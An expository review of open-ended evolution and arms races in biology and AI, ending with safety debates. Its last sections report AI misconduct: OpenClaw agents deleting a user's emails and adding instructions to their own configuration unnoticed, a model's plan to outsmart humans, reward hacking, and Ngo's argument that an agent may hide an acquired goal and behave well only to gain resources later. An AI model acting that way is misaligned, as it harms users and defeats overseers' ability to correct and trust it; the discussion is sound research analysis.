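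### The dispute over Geb

Geb is a world of 20 by 20 squares that holds at most 400 agents. Each agent's genes build a neural network, which controls when it moves, mates or kills the agent in front of it. There is no score, so which genes spread depends on what the other agents do. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while fighting and mating. Each agent used its neighbours' signals to keep going. Rebels then evolved that detected these signals, turned towards the circling agents and attacked them.

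Channon reported in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006) that Geb was the first artificial system to pass the test. He counted as components, roughly, the genes that agents used to build their networks. In a typical run of six million steps and more than 580 million births, total activity kept growing and new activity stayed positive. Diversity was bounded, so the growth came from genes that lasted longer and longer.

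Channon then criticised the test that Geb had just passed. Over a long run the shadow drifts away from the real population, so comparing them becomes less informative. The mean count is also misleading, because a single gene that survives forever raises it without limit. He therefore reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. A gene's count rose by one if it was present only in the real run and fell by one if it was present only in the shadow. He also required the median count to keep growing. Geb passed again in 15 of 20 runs. In three of the others the population effectively died out, and in two the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blamed the small population size.

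Others had already doubted that meeting the original criteria meant much. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built two toy models that he said met them, and concluded from their "underwhelming success" that open-endedness must involve something more. Channon denied that the models had met the criteria, because one produced less new activity than its shadow and the other had lower mean activity than its shadow. Stout and Spector later tried and failed to get deliberately unlifelike systems through the revised test, which is good evidence that it excludes simple tricks.

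Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019). If just over half the genes in a population are useful and never change, median activity will rise forever, even if the rest of the population is doing nothing unusual. Geb passed with bounded diversity and ever-growing activity per gene, which is the kind of pass open to this doubt. Inspecting the agents could help to resolve it, but Channon found the later networks too complicated to interpret and could say only that newer agents differed from older ones.

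His later work measured complexity directly, as the number of different genes an agent used to build its network. He varied the size of the world and the maximum number of neurons per agent. Complexity appeared to level off if he raised only one of these limits, but kept increasing if he raised both. The increase was only logarithmic in the lower limit (the maximum population or the maximum number of neurons). Each doubling of the limits therefore adds about the same number of genes, and ten such additions need limits about a thousand times as high. Geb passed the revised test, but this is far from the growth in complexity most people imagine when they compare evolution on a computer with evolution on Earth.

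Channon (2024), in *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, combined five analysis methods into one procedure and named faster growth in complexity as the grand challenge. de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied the procedure's first three steps to a world of agents that eat one another. Total activity looked unbounded in 8 of 20 runs, bounded in 4 and unclear in 8, but every run failed after correction with a shadow. They judged the curves by eye, and acknowledge that tracking individuals or species instead of genes might give a different answer. They also counted genes for traits such as speed and lifespan but not for the sensors predators use to detect prey, so they may have missed the predators' side of any arms race.

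### Change without novelty

The MODES measures are meant to show which features of open-endedness a system has, and how strongly, without sorting systems into open-ended and not. Dolson and colleagues replace the shadow with a simpler filter, which keeps a component only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. Let $F$ be the set of components that pass the filter now, $F'$ the set that passed at the previous check, and $S$ the set that passed at any earlier check. Then

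$$\text{change} = |F \setminus F'|, \qquad \text{novelty} = |F \setminus S|, \qquad \text{ecology} = -\sum_{c \in F} P(c)\log_2 P(c),$$

where the first two count the members of $F$ that are missing from the other set, and $P(c)$ is component $c$'s share of the filtered population. Complexity is the largest number of informative positions in any one genome.

The first two measures, change and novelty, together distinguish fluctuating selection from evolution that keeps producing new types. If a population keeps cycling from all rock to all paper to all scissors and back to all rock, change is 1 at every step, but novelty falls to 0 for good once all three have appeared. The ecology measure rises when several types coexist. It is 0 for a population of one type and 2 for a population of four equally common types.

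Avida illustrates the complexity measure. Like Tierra, it contains self-copying programs, but each occupies its own cell on a grid and can earn extra processing time by solving computational problems. To find a program's informative positions, a researcher replaces its instructions one at a time with a blank that does nothing, and counts those whose replacement makes the program do worse. A program of 100 instructions in which 40 replacements do harm has a complexity of 40. This method underestimates the complexity of robust programs. If two instructions back each other up, replacing either one alone does no harm, so neither counts. Dolson and colleagues found that the measures behaved in Avida as they expected from earlier work with it, which supports using the measures for their main purpose, comparing different versions of a system.

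These measures still depend on a sensible choice of components. A program that prints ever longer random numbers gets a perfect novelty score if each number counts as a component. The filter removes novelty that leaves no descendants, and the test with blank instructions removes differences that have no effect, but neither measures whether a lasting, useful difference is interesting.

### What a finite run can establish

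Bedau and colleagues defined a statistic $f(t)$ as unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by $t$, does not shrink towards zero as $t$ goes to infinity. This excludes some statistics that grow without limit. If diversity grew as the square root of time, it would reach 100 types after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, and would eventually exceed any ceiling, but it would count as bounded because diversity divided by $t$ shrinks towards zero. The definition also depends on behaviour as time goes to infinity, which no experiment can observe. In practice, researchers have usually looked at a graph and judged whether the line was flattening.

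Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several curves instead and checking whether the best one has a ceiling. They model this approach on Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *Escherichia coli*, in which 12 populations have evolved separately for more than 60,000 generations. A power law, which has no ceiling, describes the bacteria's rising fitness better than a curve that levels off. The populations evolve without phages, so this is not an arms race between species. In several populations, however, different types of bacteria have come to depend on one another's numbers or waste products.

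Two made-up curves illustrate how much such a result can prove. The first is a power law, $(1+t/200)^{0.095}$, which grows without limit. The second, $1+0.75\,t/(t+6000)$, never exceeds 1.75.

| Generations | Power law | Curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| 20,000 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| 50,000 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.25 | 1.75 |

From 10,000 to 50,000 generations, the two curves never differ by more than 0.03. Precise measurements from many populations can still favour one over the other, particularly with data from the early generations, where they are further apart. A result favouring the power law would be evidence against this particular ceiling, but it would not exclude a curve that follows the power law for 100,000 generations and then flattens. Rising fitness also doesn't require novelty, because bacteria could keep getting fitter by refining the same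 few abilities. And the power law in the table would fail the strict definition of unbounded, because it grows more slowly than time.

The same difficulty affects definitions based on complexity. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) defines a system as open-ended if, for every time $t$, there is a later time $t'$ at which it is more complex. No finite run can show whether a system meets this definition, because an open-ended system can plateau for any length of time, and a system that is not open-ended can become more complex for any length of time before it stops for good. In his work on Geb's complexity, Channon therefore recommends reporting how far growth has continued and which limits had to be raised to sustain it. Every real system has a limit, if only the number of atoms or the amount of computer memory, so "unbounded diversity"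 can only mean that the system has not reached it yet.

### Outlasting repetition

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, avoid infinity by comparing a system with what it could do alone. Consider a row of $w$ cells, each either 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that determines the next row from the present one. There are only $2^w$ possible rows. Once a row recurs, everything that followed it must follow again, so the system has to start repeating itself within

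$$t_P = 2^w$$

steps. A row of three cells repeats within 8 steps, and a row of ten within 1,024.

Something outside the row can change the row's rule from time to time. Adams and colleagues call the row's evolution unbounded if its states, or the sequence of its rules, take longer than $t_P$ to repeat. They call it innovative if no single fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states. They require both for open-endedness, and the second condition excludes a row that avoids repetition only because it is part of a larger system with one unchanging rule.

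They compared three ways of changing the rule. All three could produce open-ended behaviour, but it became rarer in larger systems unless the changes depended on the row's own state. Such state-dependent changes loosely resemble an arms race, in which each side's behaviour alters the conditions the other side faces. But nothing in these rows competes or reproduces, and a new sequence of 0s and 1s need not be useful or complex. With 300 cells, the time limit is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ steps, so nobody could watch such a system long enough to see whether it exceeds the limit. Adams and colleagues suggest looking only for innovation in such cases.

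### An observer who learns

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. A system produces a series of artefacts, which could be organisms, strategies or inventions. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer predicts artefact $T$ and makes an error of $\ell(t,T)$. The series is novel if, however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

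$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more always improves the prediction of any given later artefact:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An open-ended system has both properties. Suppose each version of a game-playing program keeps all its earlier tricks and adds one. The observer expects future versions to use only the tricks seen so far, and the error is the number of tricks the observer misses.

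| Versions seen | Error on version 4 | Error on version 5 | Error on version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The observer's prediction errors increase along each row, so the series is novel, and decrease down each column, so it is learnable. A television showing random noise is not novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned what the noise is like, later noise is no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the series is not learnable, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. A population that cycles through rock, paper and scissors fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has seen the cycle a few times can predict every later step.

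Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. They imagine a series of new aircraft designs that an engineering student finds both surprising and instructive. A mouse can learn nothing from the same designs, and an alien with far greater knowledge finds nothing new in them. They treat humans as the most important observers, particularly for safety. They also require the observer to choose the measure of error before seeing the system, so that nobody can pick a measure to suit the result. Two careful observers can still disagree about the same run. However, the activity statistics also depend on a human choice of components, so an observer-based definition mostly makes an existing problem explicit.

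Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended up to some time horizon. They estimate that AdA, DeepMind's agent for unfamiliar tasks, is open-ended for about a month of training, after which novelty levels off because the tasks and the agent's network are limited. They count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding winning moves that experts did not expect but could learn from. Their definition can therefore include a system that has no abilities outside one board game.

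### Parts that can be reused

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) object in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* that predictability describes only a system's output. They want to measure whether the system has acquired parts it can recombine. Let $P$ be a finite set of basic operations, such as comparing two things or retrieving a memory, and $C$ a set of ways to combine them, such as doing one after another or repeating one. The closure $\mathcal{L}(P,C)$ is everything that can be built from $P$ using $C$. It can be infinite even if $P$ is tiny, as when 0 and the rule "add one" generate all the natural numbers.

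That example also shows why an infinite closure isn't enough, since endless counting produces only trivial novelty. Momennejad and Raileanu therefore look for the smallest set of parts that covers a wide range of useful tasks. They criticise autocurricula for rewarding ever harder behaviour without checking whether the agent is learning anything reusable. One of the measures they propose is how often the same operation appears in unrelated kinds of task. Another tests whether the agent can recombine the same operations to cope when the world changes.

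For now, the proposal is a research programme. There is no agreed way to make the measurements, and identifying the basic operations inside a large neural network is a hard problem. But the proposal connects open-endedness with transfer, which the older definitions leave out.

### Hide-and-seek and Core War

For hide-and-seek, the natural components are the six strategies. Novelty was positive each time one appeared, the last at about 458 million games. If training had continued without a seventh strategy appearing, forts and locked ramps would have kept adding to total activity while new activity fell to zero. Dolson and colleagues list this pattern as "uncreative". If the components were instead the network's individual parameter settings, every update would produce new components, and almost none would last. A neutral shadow would also be hard to construct, because training adjusts a network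 gradually and has no births or deaths to copy.

Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, the experiment was open-ended at most up to a horizon. Box surfing was novel to the researchers, who had expected the race to be over. It is less clear whether it was learnable, because they had watched the first four phases and still did not foresee it. A fair test would be to ask people who had seen different amounts of the training to predict what came next. The agents would probably do badly on Momennejad and Raileanu's measures, since they could build a shelter around themselves but gained no advantage in building one around a cylinder.

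For Core War, the result depends on whether the components are the warriors' programs or their patterns of wins and losses against human-written warriors. The 96 runs of Digital Red Queen kept producing varied programs to the end, but the win-loss patterns of successive champions differed less and less. This slowdown followed a logarithmic curve, and as with the bacteria, the data cannot show whether it would have continued. The MODES measures would at least distinguish a champion that fights in a new way from one that revives an old strategy, whereas a count of cycles shows only which warriors beat which.

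The method used for Avida could also help explain why the warriors' code stayed varied while their behaviour converged. A researcher could replace each instruction in a champion in turn with one that does nothing, and rerun its battles. If the champions' code became similar once the instructions that didn't affect the results were removed, most of the variety would have been in code that had no effect. If the code stayed different, the runs would have produced different ways to get the same results.

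## When arms races escalate, stall or cycle: the cases compared

The table compares the eight cases. The last two are only partly arms races, because whatever supplies the new tasks often acts more like a teacher than a rival.

| Case | Did ability rise? | What stopped or slowed it | Did it transfer? | Could observers have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newts and garter snakes | Yes in snakes, uncertain in newts | In some places, snakes too far ahead | No sign of it | How resistance works, yes; which side would lead, no |
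| Bacteria and phages | Yes, then mostly fluctuation | Fitness costs, missing mutations, extinction | No sign of it beyond infection and defence | The general pattern, yes; lambda's new receptor looked very unlikely |
| Human brain | Size rose; ability is an inference | Disputed, perhaps energy or birth | Very broad, but the cause is uncertain | Nobody was there to predict it |
| Coevolved robots and Core War | Sometimes; simple robots went in circles | Cycles, forgetting, one-sided contests | Only to unfamiliar opponents | Many tactics, yes; simulator exploits, no |
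| Go and StarCraft | Yes, past human level in Go | No clear end, but blind spots remain | The method did, the skill did not | High strength, yes; the ring weakness, apparently not |
| Hide-and-seek | Probably, through six phases | The arena ran out of useful moves | Slightly, on three of five tasks | The first four phases, yes; box surfing, no |
| Adaptive training worlds | Yes | Limits on possible tasks, computing | Yes, to new tasks of similar kinds | Mostly, since people chose the kinds of task |
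| Self-set problems | Yes, but long runs often declined | Faulty, repetitive or useless problems | Partly, from programs and games to mathematics | The gains, yes; the way questions decayed, no |

Ability rose for a time in every row, if brain size counts as a rough sign of it. Transfer was rarer and, humans aside, was broadest in the adaptive worlds. DeepMind's AdA, one of the most adaptable agents there, trained without rivals.

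### Costs and large leads

In the simplest models of conflict, both sides can escalate for ever. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, give an example in which a cheetah of speed $x$ catches an impala of speed $y$ with probability

$$z = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y-x}}.$$

A small gain in speed by either animal changes this probability by $z(1-z)$ times the gain. If the two are equally fast, $z$ is 0.5 and this factor is 0.25, whether both run at speed 1 or at speed 100, so the incentive to get faster doesn't weaken as long as they stay evenly matched.

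Extra speed may also have a drawback, such as more fragile legs. If that drawback is 0.1 per unit at speed 1, 0.2 at speed 2 and so on, the race stops at speed 2.5, where the drawback equals the benefit. A large lead can also stop the race, even if speed has no drawback. If cheetahs get 4 units ahead, they catch 98 per cent of the impalas they chase, and extra speed is worth only about 0.018 per unit to either side.

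*Pseudomonas* and its phage escalated more often in rich broth than in poor broth, which fits the explanation that the drawbacks of new adaptations limit escalation. *Ochrobactrum* doesn't fit it. Resistance to its phage had no measurable drawback yet hardly spread when other species of bacteria were present, so small drawbacks allow escalation but are not enough to start it.

A large lead can suspend a race by making the other side's small improvements useless, as with the garter snakes that can safely eat every local newt. A big enough improvement can still restart the race. In hide-and-seek, the seekers eventually discovered box surfing after the hiders had locked away the ramps. Queller and Strassmann add that a lead can also weaken selection if better predators reduce the number of prey and the two then meet less often, because the prey then have less need to respond.

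### Ways to win and memory of old opponents

Real cheetahs and impalas can also become more agile and alert, sharpen their senses, and change their daily routine and choice of habitat. Queller and Strassmann expect conflict to drive long races in many traits at once, because a side that is losing in one trait can improve in another. Phage lambda did something like this when it evolved to use a second receptor.

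In StarCraft, having many ways to win had the opposite effect, because some of the main strategies beat one another in a cycle. So the number of ways to win matters less than whether new strategies also beat the old ones.

A record of past opponents helps to break such rings, as it did in Core War. Some organisms keep comparable records. The vertebrate immune system learns to recognise particular attackers and responds better the next time, and CRISPR does a similar job for bacteria against phages. Losing old defences can be disastrous. With no predators around, birds on Guam had apparently lost defences that took resources to maintain, and the brown tree snake devastated them when it arrived.

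Nolfi and Floreano's robots improved without an archive once the prey had a better camera, and they tended to beat robots that had evolved with an archive. An archive seems to help most when new tactics would otherwise replace older ones that are still useful.

### New variation and a richer world

Early races between phages and *E. coli* B ended quickly because the phages rarely produced the mutations they needed. But an arms race can increase the supply of variation. Queller and Strassmann describe an experiment in which *Pseudomonas* evolved a higher mutation rate in the presence of a phage. In another, phages moved twice as far genetically from their ancestor when the bacteria they faced could evolve as when the bacteria could not. This shows that a responding opponent speeds up genetic change, though genetic distance does not measure ability.

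New variation prolongs improvement only if something reliably selects the useful part of it. In R-Zero, one language model could keep writing new questions indefinitely, but its questions became faulty and repetitive, and the other model got worse.

A richer environment helped in hide-and-seek, where more strategies emerged when the layout of the arena varied. Go is a strong counterexample to the idea that escalation needs a rich environment. It has a plain board and few rules, yet self-play took programs far past human level. *Pseudomonas* and its phages are another, since they escalated in a tube of broth but fluctuated from the start in soil, which is much richer.

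No single condition predicts the outcome in every case. Large leads and the drawbacks of further escalation explain many of the races that stopped, and strategies that beat one another in a ring explain many of the cycles. New variation and a rich environment mainly affect how long a race lasts before the competitors run out of useful moves.

### Brain expansion and autocurricula

If the social hypotheses are right, human ancestors and self-play programs both improved because their rivals did. But they kept what they learned in different ways. A child inherits its parents' genes but gets what they learned only through teaching or imitation. A Go program trained by self-play uses the same network from one game to the next, so it keeps what it has learned except where later training overwrites it.

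Cooperation probably played a larger part in human evolution than in most autocurricula. In Go, one side's gain is the other's loss. Hiders work as a team, but they all receive the same reward, so none can benefit by cheating the others. People, by contrast, depend on partners who might cheat. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that mammals don't learn to handle such relationships from nothing. Hormones such as oxytocin, which support the bond between mother and infant, also support pair bonds and friendships.

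But cooperation does not always favour intelligence. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that in social mammals, brains tend to become smaller as group members become more closely related and divide up their work. The specialised castes of some social insects also have smaller brains. This agrees with González-Forero and Gardner's energy model, in which a skilled partner reduced the need for a large brain.

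Most arms races in nature seem to demand only narrow abilities from the competitors. Queller and Strassmann cite an estimate that proteins that interact with viruses account for 30 per cent of the adaptive changes in the conserved part of the human protein set. This very long race has improved people's defences against viruses, but there is no reason to think it improved their reasoning. Conflict can favour more general abilities when attackers are too varied for fixed defences, as the immune system's capacity to learn suggests. Human rivals may have been varied enough to favour general learning, since they could use strength, alliances, deception or new tools.

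Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that self-play as researchers had practised it was "too narrow", though useful for skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. The transfer tests in hide-and-seek support his view. SPIRAL is evidence against the strongest form of it, because language models that practised three simple games improved at mathematics. The gains were small, however, for models that had already had further training.

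The two processes also have different limits. A larger brain needs more energy, so brain growth should stop when the extra energy needed outweighs the benefits. In most self-play, a larger network has no disadvantage within the game. Researchers pay for the computing and can continue training for as long as they think the gains justify the expense, but most autocurricula put no pressure on agents to use less computing. In humans, the pressure to save energy might even have helped to make intelligence general, if one flexible brain needs less energy than many specialised circuits, though this is speculation.

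### Compounding innovation

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues use the term "compounding innovation" for a process in which each innovation creates opportunities for further ones, as in human technology. They argued that multi-agent learning had not yet achieved this. Arms races in two-player zero-sum games eventually stop producing new situations. Agents that copy a skilled companion can learn only what the companion already does. If innovating takes extra effort, copiers do better than innovators, so innovators become rarer and there is less worth copying.

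Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argued that human culture overcame these limits by combining rivalry with cooperation, social learning and language. Language let people store knowledge across a group, so the total could keep growing even when energy limited the size of each brain. They therefore expected a system that combined these processes to have a better chance of overcoming such limits than one that relied on only one of them.

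Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) have since found evidence of accumulation in artificial agents. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, they trained successive generations of agents, each starting from scratch. A new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but less and less often as training went on, and it earned rewards only for its own success. On a task of learning a sequence of digits, agents with one earlier generation to learn from did better than an agent that trained alone for the length of five generations. On a route-planning task, accumulation also beat training alone, but generations after the second added less.

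Cook and colleagues also tested a version in which agents learned within a single episode, after practising with an artificial teacher. The agents accumulated less if the teacher was too accurate, apparently because they relied on it and explored too little. Compounding innovation therefore needs a balance between copying and independent discovery. However, the tasks were small and left little room for further invention.

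Language models have made larger experiments possible. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents had to find food on a grid, lived for at most 100 steps and could leave texts for others. In the main version, agents repeatedly extended earlier texts, and the longest line of descent among the texts averaged 175 steps. Lines stayed short when agents could not see existing texts, but this result is partly built into the experiment, since agents cannot extend a text they cannot see.

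An AI model rated most of the texts zero for novelty, and in the main version it rated only about 0.4 per cent medium or high. Populations that could not see earlier texts lasted longer, averaging 2,251 steps compared with 1,671. The paper suggests that having less to think about helped them survive. Texts accumulated, but the survival times are no evidence that the agents became better at living in their world.

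*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) provides stronger evidence that ability can accumulate. Its agents improved their own workflows and use of tools, and shared their experience with the group. For the same number of evolved agents, this worked substantially better than having each agent build on its own history. The improvements also transferred to other GPT and Claude models, which is different from transferring to other kinds of task.

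Agents can also pass on a language they have invented. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents cooperated to treat an imaginary alien. One saw the symptoms and the other knew the remedies, and every character they sent used up time. When time was short and they could discuss their conventions between rounds, strong models developed compact languages that people could not understand. Newcomers learned these languages by watching them in use, without seeing the discussions in which the agents had defined them. Weaker models that had failed to invent a language could learn an existing one.

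Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the potential for cumulative cultural evolution. Their experiment shows invention and transmission, but accumulation would also require later generations to keep improving what they inherit.

A large population is not enough. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that 27,269 agents there developed apparent political and economic institutions within three to five days, but leaves open whether they shared beliefs or were repeating patterns from their training data. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports 1.6 million registered agents and treats the network as a failure of collective intelligence, although the individual agents are competent.

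The agents may be too alike. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it an open question how far a group of similar language models can become more intelligent by working together. Sutskever told Patel that pretrained models resemble one another because they learn from the same data, and that extra copies of one thinker would bring diminishing returns. He suggested that competition could help, because an agent that sees others pursuing one approach has a reason to try another.

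Artificial agents can build on one another's discoveries for at least a few generations, so the claim that multi-agent learning lacks compounding innovation now needs qualifying. No one has yet shown that they can do so for long. The clearest gains came from sharing experience, with little or no direct rivalry. The language models also started with a great deal of human culture, so their progress is weak evidence about whether agents could build a culture from nothing.

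### The dispute over the human example

Supporters of autocurricula can point to human evolution as one apparent success. Human ancestors lived among rivals and faced challenges that nobody designed, and their descendants can do mathematics. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think a social arms race like Humphrey's ratchet might have contributed. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) also presents the growth of intelligence as a social process, although its examples include collaboration as well as debate.

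The human example shows that rivalry is compatible with the evolution of general intelligence, but not that rivalry was the main cause or that it would usually have this effect. Many other animals have competed with intelligent rivals for millions of years without developing anything like mathematics. Queller and Strassmann note that the social explanation of brain size could be true of humans even if it fails for primates in general.

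The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), attributes humans' rapid overtaking of other animals to cultural transmission. He was responding to a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become capable in many areas at once, while the methods that keep them aligned with human aims fail. People often cite humans' rapid rise to support this prediction.

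In Pope's account, animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Evolution keeps only small changes in genes. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this view, brains improved gradually, and progress accelerated when people began to pass on enough of what they learned.

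Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters, directly improves the model that people will use. Developers do not spend most of their computing on millions of short-lived learners and then delete them. If he is right, the human leap is no reason to expect a similar leap from competing agents.

The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If culture preserved one part in ten million, its advantage would fall from about 100,000 times to about 120 times. The calculation also treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, although Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better.

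Cultural transmission alone may not explain the human leap either. Whales and birds have traditions of song and foraging, and Cook and colleagues cite evidence that birds' homing routes become more efficient over generations. These animals did not overtake other species, so something else must have changed in humans, such as language or the amount of knowledge they could pass on accurately.

Pope also argues more broadly that if people understand why the human leap happened, and AI development lacks the same mechanism, they should not use evolution to forecast AI progress at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one event does not make all of evolution irrelevant. Applied consistently, Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases.

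Pope's contrast between evolution and AI training fits AlphaZero better than many current agents. AlphaZero's network keeps what it learns from its games. An agent that uses a language model with fixed parameters can solve a problem and lose the solution when the task ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. Written notes, shared experience and further training can preserve some of this knowledge. Preserving it might bring a gain like the one Pope attributes to culture, but probably a much smaller one, because developers already train each new leading model with far more compute than the last.

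Pope still thought AI progress could become very fast if AI systems helped with AI research or sought out training data that gave them useful abilities. Neither process requires an arms race between agents. An experiment could separate the effects of rivalry and culture by giving the same agents either rivals or fixed tasks, and either a shared record of past discoveries or none. If Pope is right about the importance of culture, most of the long-term gain should come from the shared record. If rivalry is the main driver, agents with rivals should keep improving even without the record.

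## Whether competition teaches more than designers can specify

Some researchers argue that competition can teach AI systems skills that their designers never specified, perhaps faster than anyone can examine them. The argument has six steps:

1. Designers fix the rules of an environment and the condition for winning.
2. Opponents determine which problems a learner must solve in order to win.
3. The opponents are learning too, so the problems change during training, and nobody writes the new ones down.
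4. The learner therefore acquires skills that nobody specified.
5. Opponents may drive one another to improve faster than people can study the results.
6. The skills may therefore grow faster than anyone can examine them.

Steps 1 to 3 describe self-play accurately, and step 4 follows from them. But step 4 is true of nearly all machine learning, since nobody writes down how a neural network should tell a cat from a dog. The argument matters more if people could not have predicted the skills, or cannot find them once a system has them. OpenAI's team didn't specify fort-building in hide-and-seek, but wasn't surprised by it. The team was surprised by box surfing, though anyone watching could see it. The ring weakness in Go programs went unnoticed for years, which shows that people can also overlook what a system has failed to learn.

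### Skills and goals

An agent can learn an unspecified skill while pursuing the goal its designers gave it. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards, and the agent incentives are what the trained agent pursues. Evolution rewards survival and reproduction, for example, but people pursue food and sex, and may overeat or use birth control.

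Suppose designers reward simulated agents for gathering food. If the agents learn to form alliances because allies find more food, they have learned a skill the designers didn't specify. If they find a bug that sets the food counter to a million, the reward has failed to capture what the designers wanted. If they keep gathering food after it stops earning a reward, they may have acquired a goal of their own, or they may just be repeating a habit.

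In many experiments, competing agents learned skills that their designers hadn't specified, and in several the rewards were badly written. But there is very little evidence that the agents developed goals their designers hadn't specified. The hide-and-seek agents' tricks all helped them score, and the Absolute Zero model's instructions partly explain its plan to outsmart humans.

Ecoffet and colleagues also point out that it can be good for an agent's own aims to differ from the explicit incentives. Much of what people value, such as justice and art, would disappear if everyone cared only about having as many descendants as possible.

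### The case for the claim

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts building general AI by hand with creating an algorithm that learns how to produce it. Such an algorithm would have to learn how to design networks and their learning algorithms, and generate environments to train them in. Clune cites Darwinian evolution as a precedent, since it is a simple process that produced human intelligence. He argues that either approach could succeed first. His argument supports the idea that designers need not specify every skill, but it doesn't depend on competition, because an algorithm could generate useful environments without opponents.

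In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that it may be very hard to write a series of tasks that would teach general intelligence, but that competition and cooperation among agents in a rich simulated world could supply such a series automatically. He predicted that the reward would not directly encourage the agents' most intelligent behaviour. For example, agents competing for simulated food might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. Researchers would care much more about these skills than about the food, but would find them harder to recognise and reward.

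Ngo then extended the argument from skills to goals. An agent that has found it useful to amass resources throughout a long training period may come to want them for their own sake. If its developers then briefly train it to run a company for someone else, it could give up that goal, or it could keep it and work out that behaving well now will bring it more resources later. In either case it would look like a good manager at first. Ngo thought the agent would more likely keep the goal, because that takes only one extra inference, while giving it up means undoing a long period of reinforcement.

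This depends on whether later training can change deep-seated motives. Ecoffet and colleagues cite some evidence that selection can change them. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations, although evolution had been shaping foxes for far longer. But the breeders selected for tameness directly and could see which foxes had it, whereas Ngo's agent would have a reason to hide its motives.

Ngo's remedy was to put human instructions into the simulated world and reward agents heavily for following them, especially when the instructions conflicted with their existing motives. Readers of the post objected that agents might obey only because obedience helped them survive. One suggested that agents told to jump, and scored by how long they stay off the ground, could learn to leap from cliffs. Ngo acknowledged the concern about motives, but hoped that starting such training early would make a large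 difference.

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo called multi-agent training one of the most dangerous ways to build general AI, because competition with other humans plausibly drove the evolution of deception, manipulation and the desire for power. His argument depends on what drove human evolution, which is uncertain.

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-ended systems in general are hard to guide because they often lack a well-defined objective that people could adjust and are increasingly unpredictable by design. People also need to understand at least part of what a system produces before they can direct it. If they can no longer understand that much, the system is no longer learnable, so under Hughes and colleagues' definition it stops being open-ended for human observers. The outcome in step 6 would then be a failure of open-endedness as well as a danger. Hughes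 and colleagues want systems that explain their discoveries and draw people's attention to unexpected ones.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, add that a safety check can go out of date. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from a product $A$, and $\varepsilon$ the most harm that is acceptable. In their definition, safety certification fails if, for some times $t < t' < t^*$,

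$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \varepsilon.$$

The product at time $t'$ looks acceptable, but a later one does not. As written, the condition covers only dangers that the observer can foresee, because both estimates use what the observer knows at time $t$. It would be worse if the observer expected little harm from the later product and were wrong. Novelty alone does not make this likely, since an unpredictable product can be harmless.

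The examples come from OpenClaw, a system of AI agents that people use for everyday tasks. One agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. Another set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the resulting change in its behaviour only two weeks later. These incidents show why systems that keep changing need repeated checks, but neither involved agents competing with each other.

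### The replies

The rules of an environment limit what agents can learn from it. Hughes and colleagues note that self-play at Go cannot by itself lead to new science, which requires combining ideas from different fields. The game's rules keep the search manageable, and people can learn from the results partly because they invented the game. This argument is strong for board games and simple simulations but weaker for language models that write programs or use the internet, where the rules allow far more. Designers may also be wrong about what their rules allow, as in hide-and-seek.

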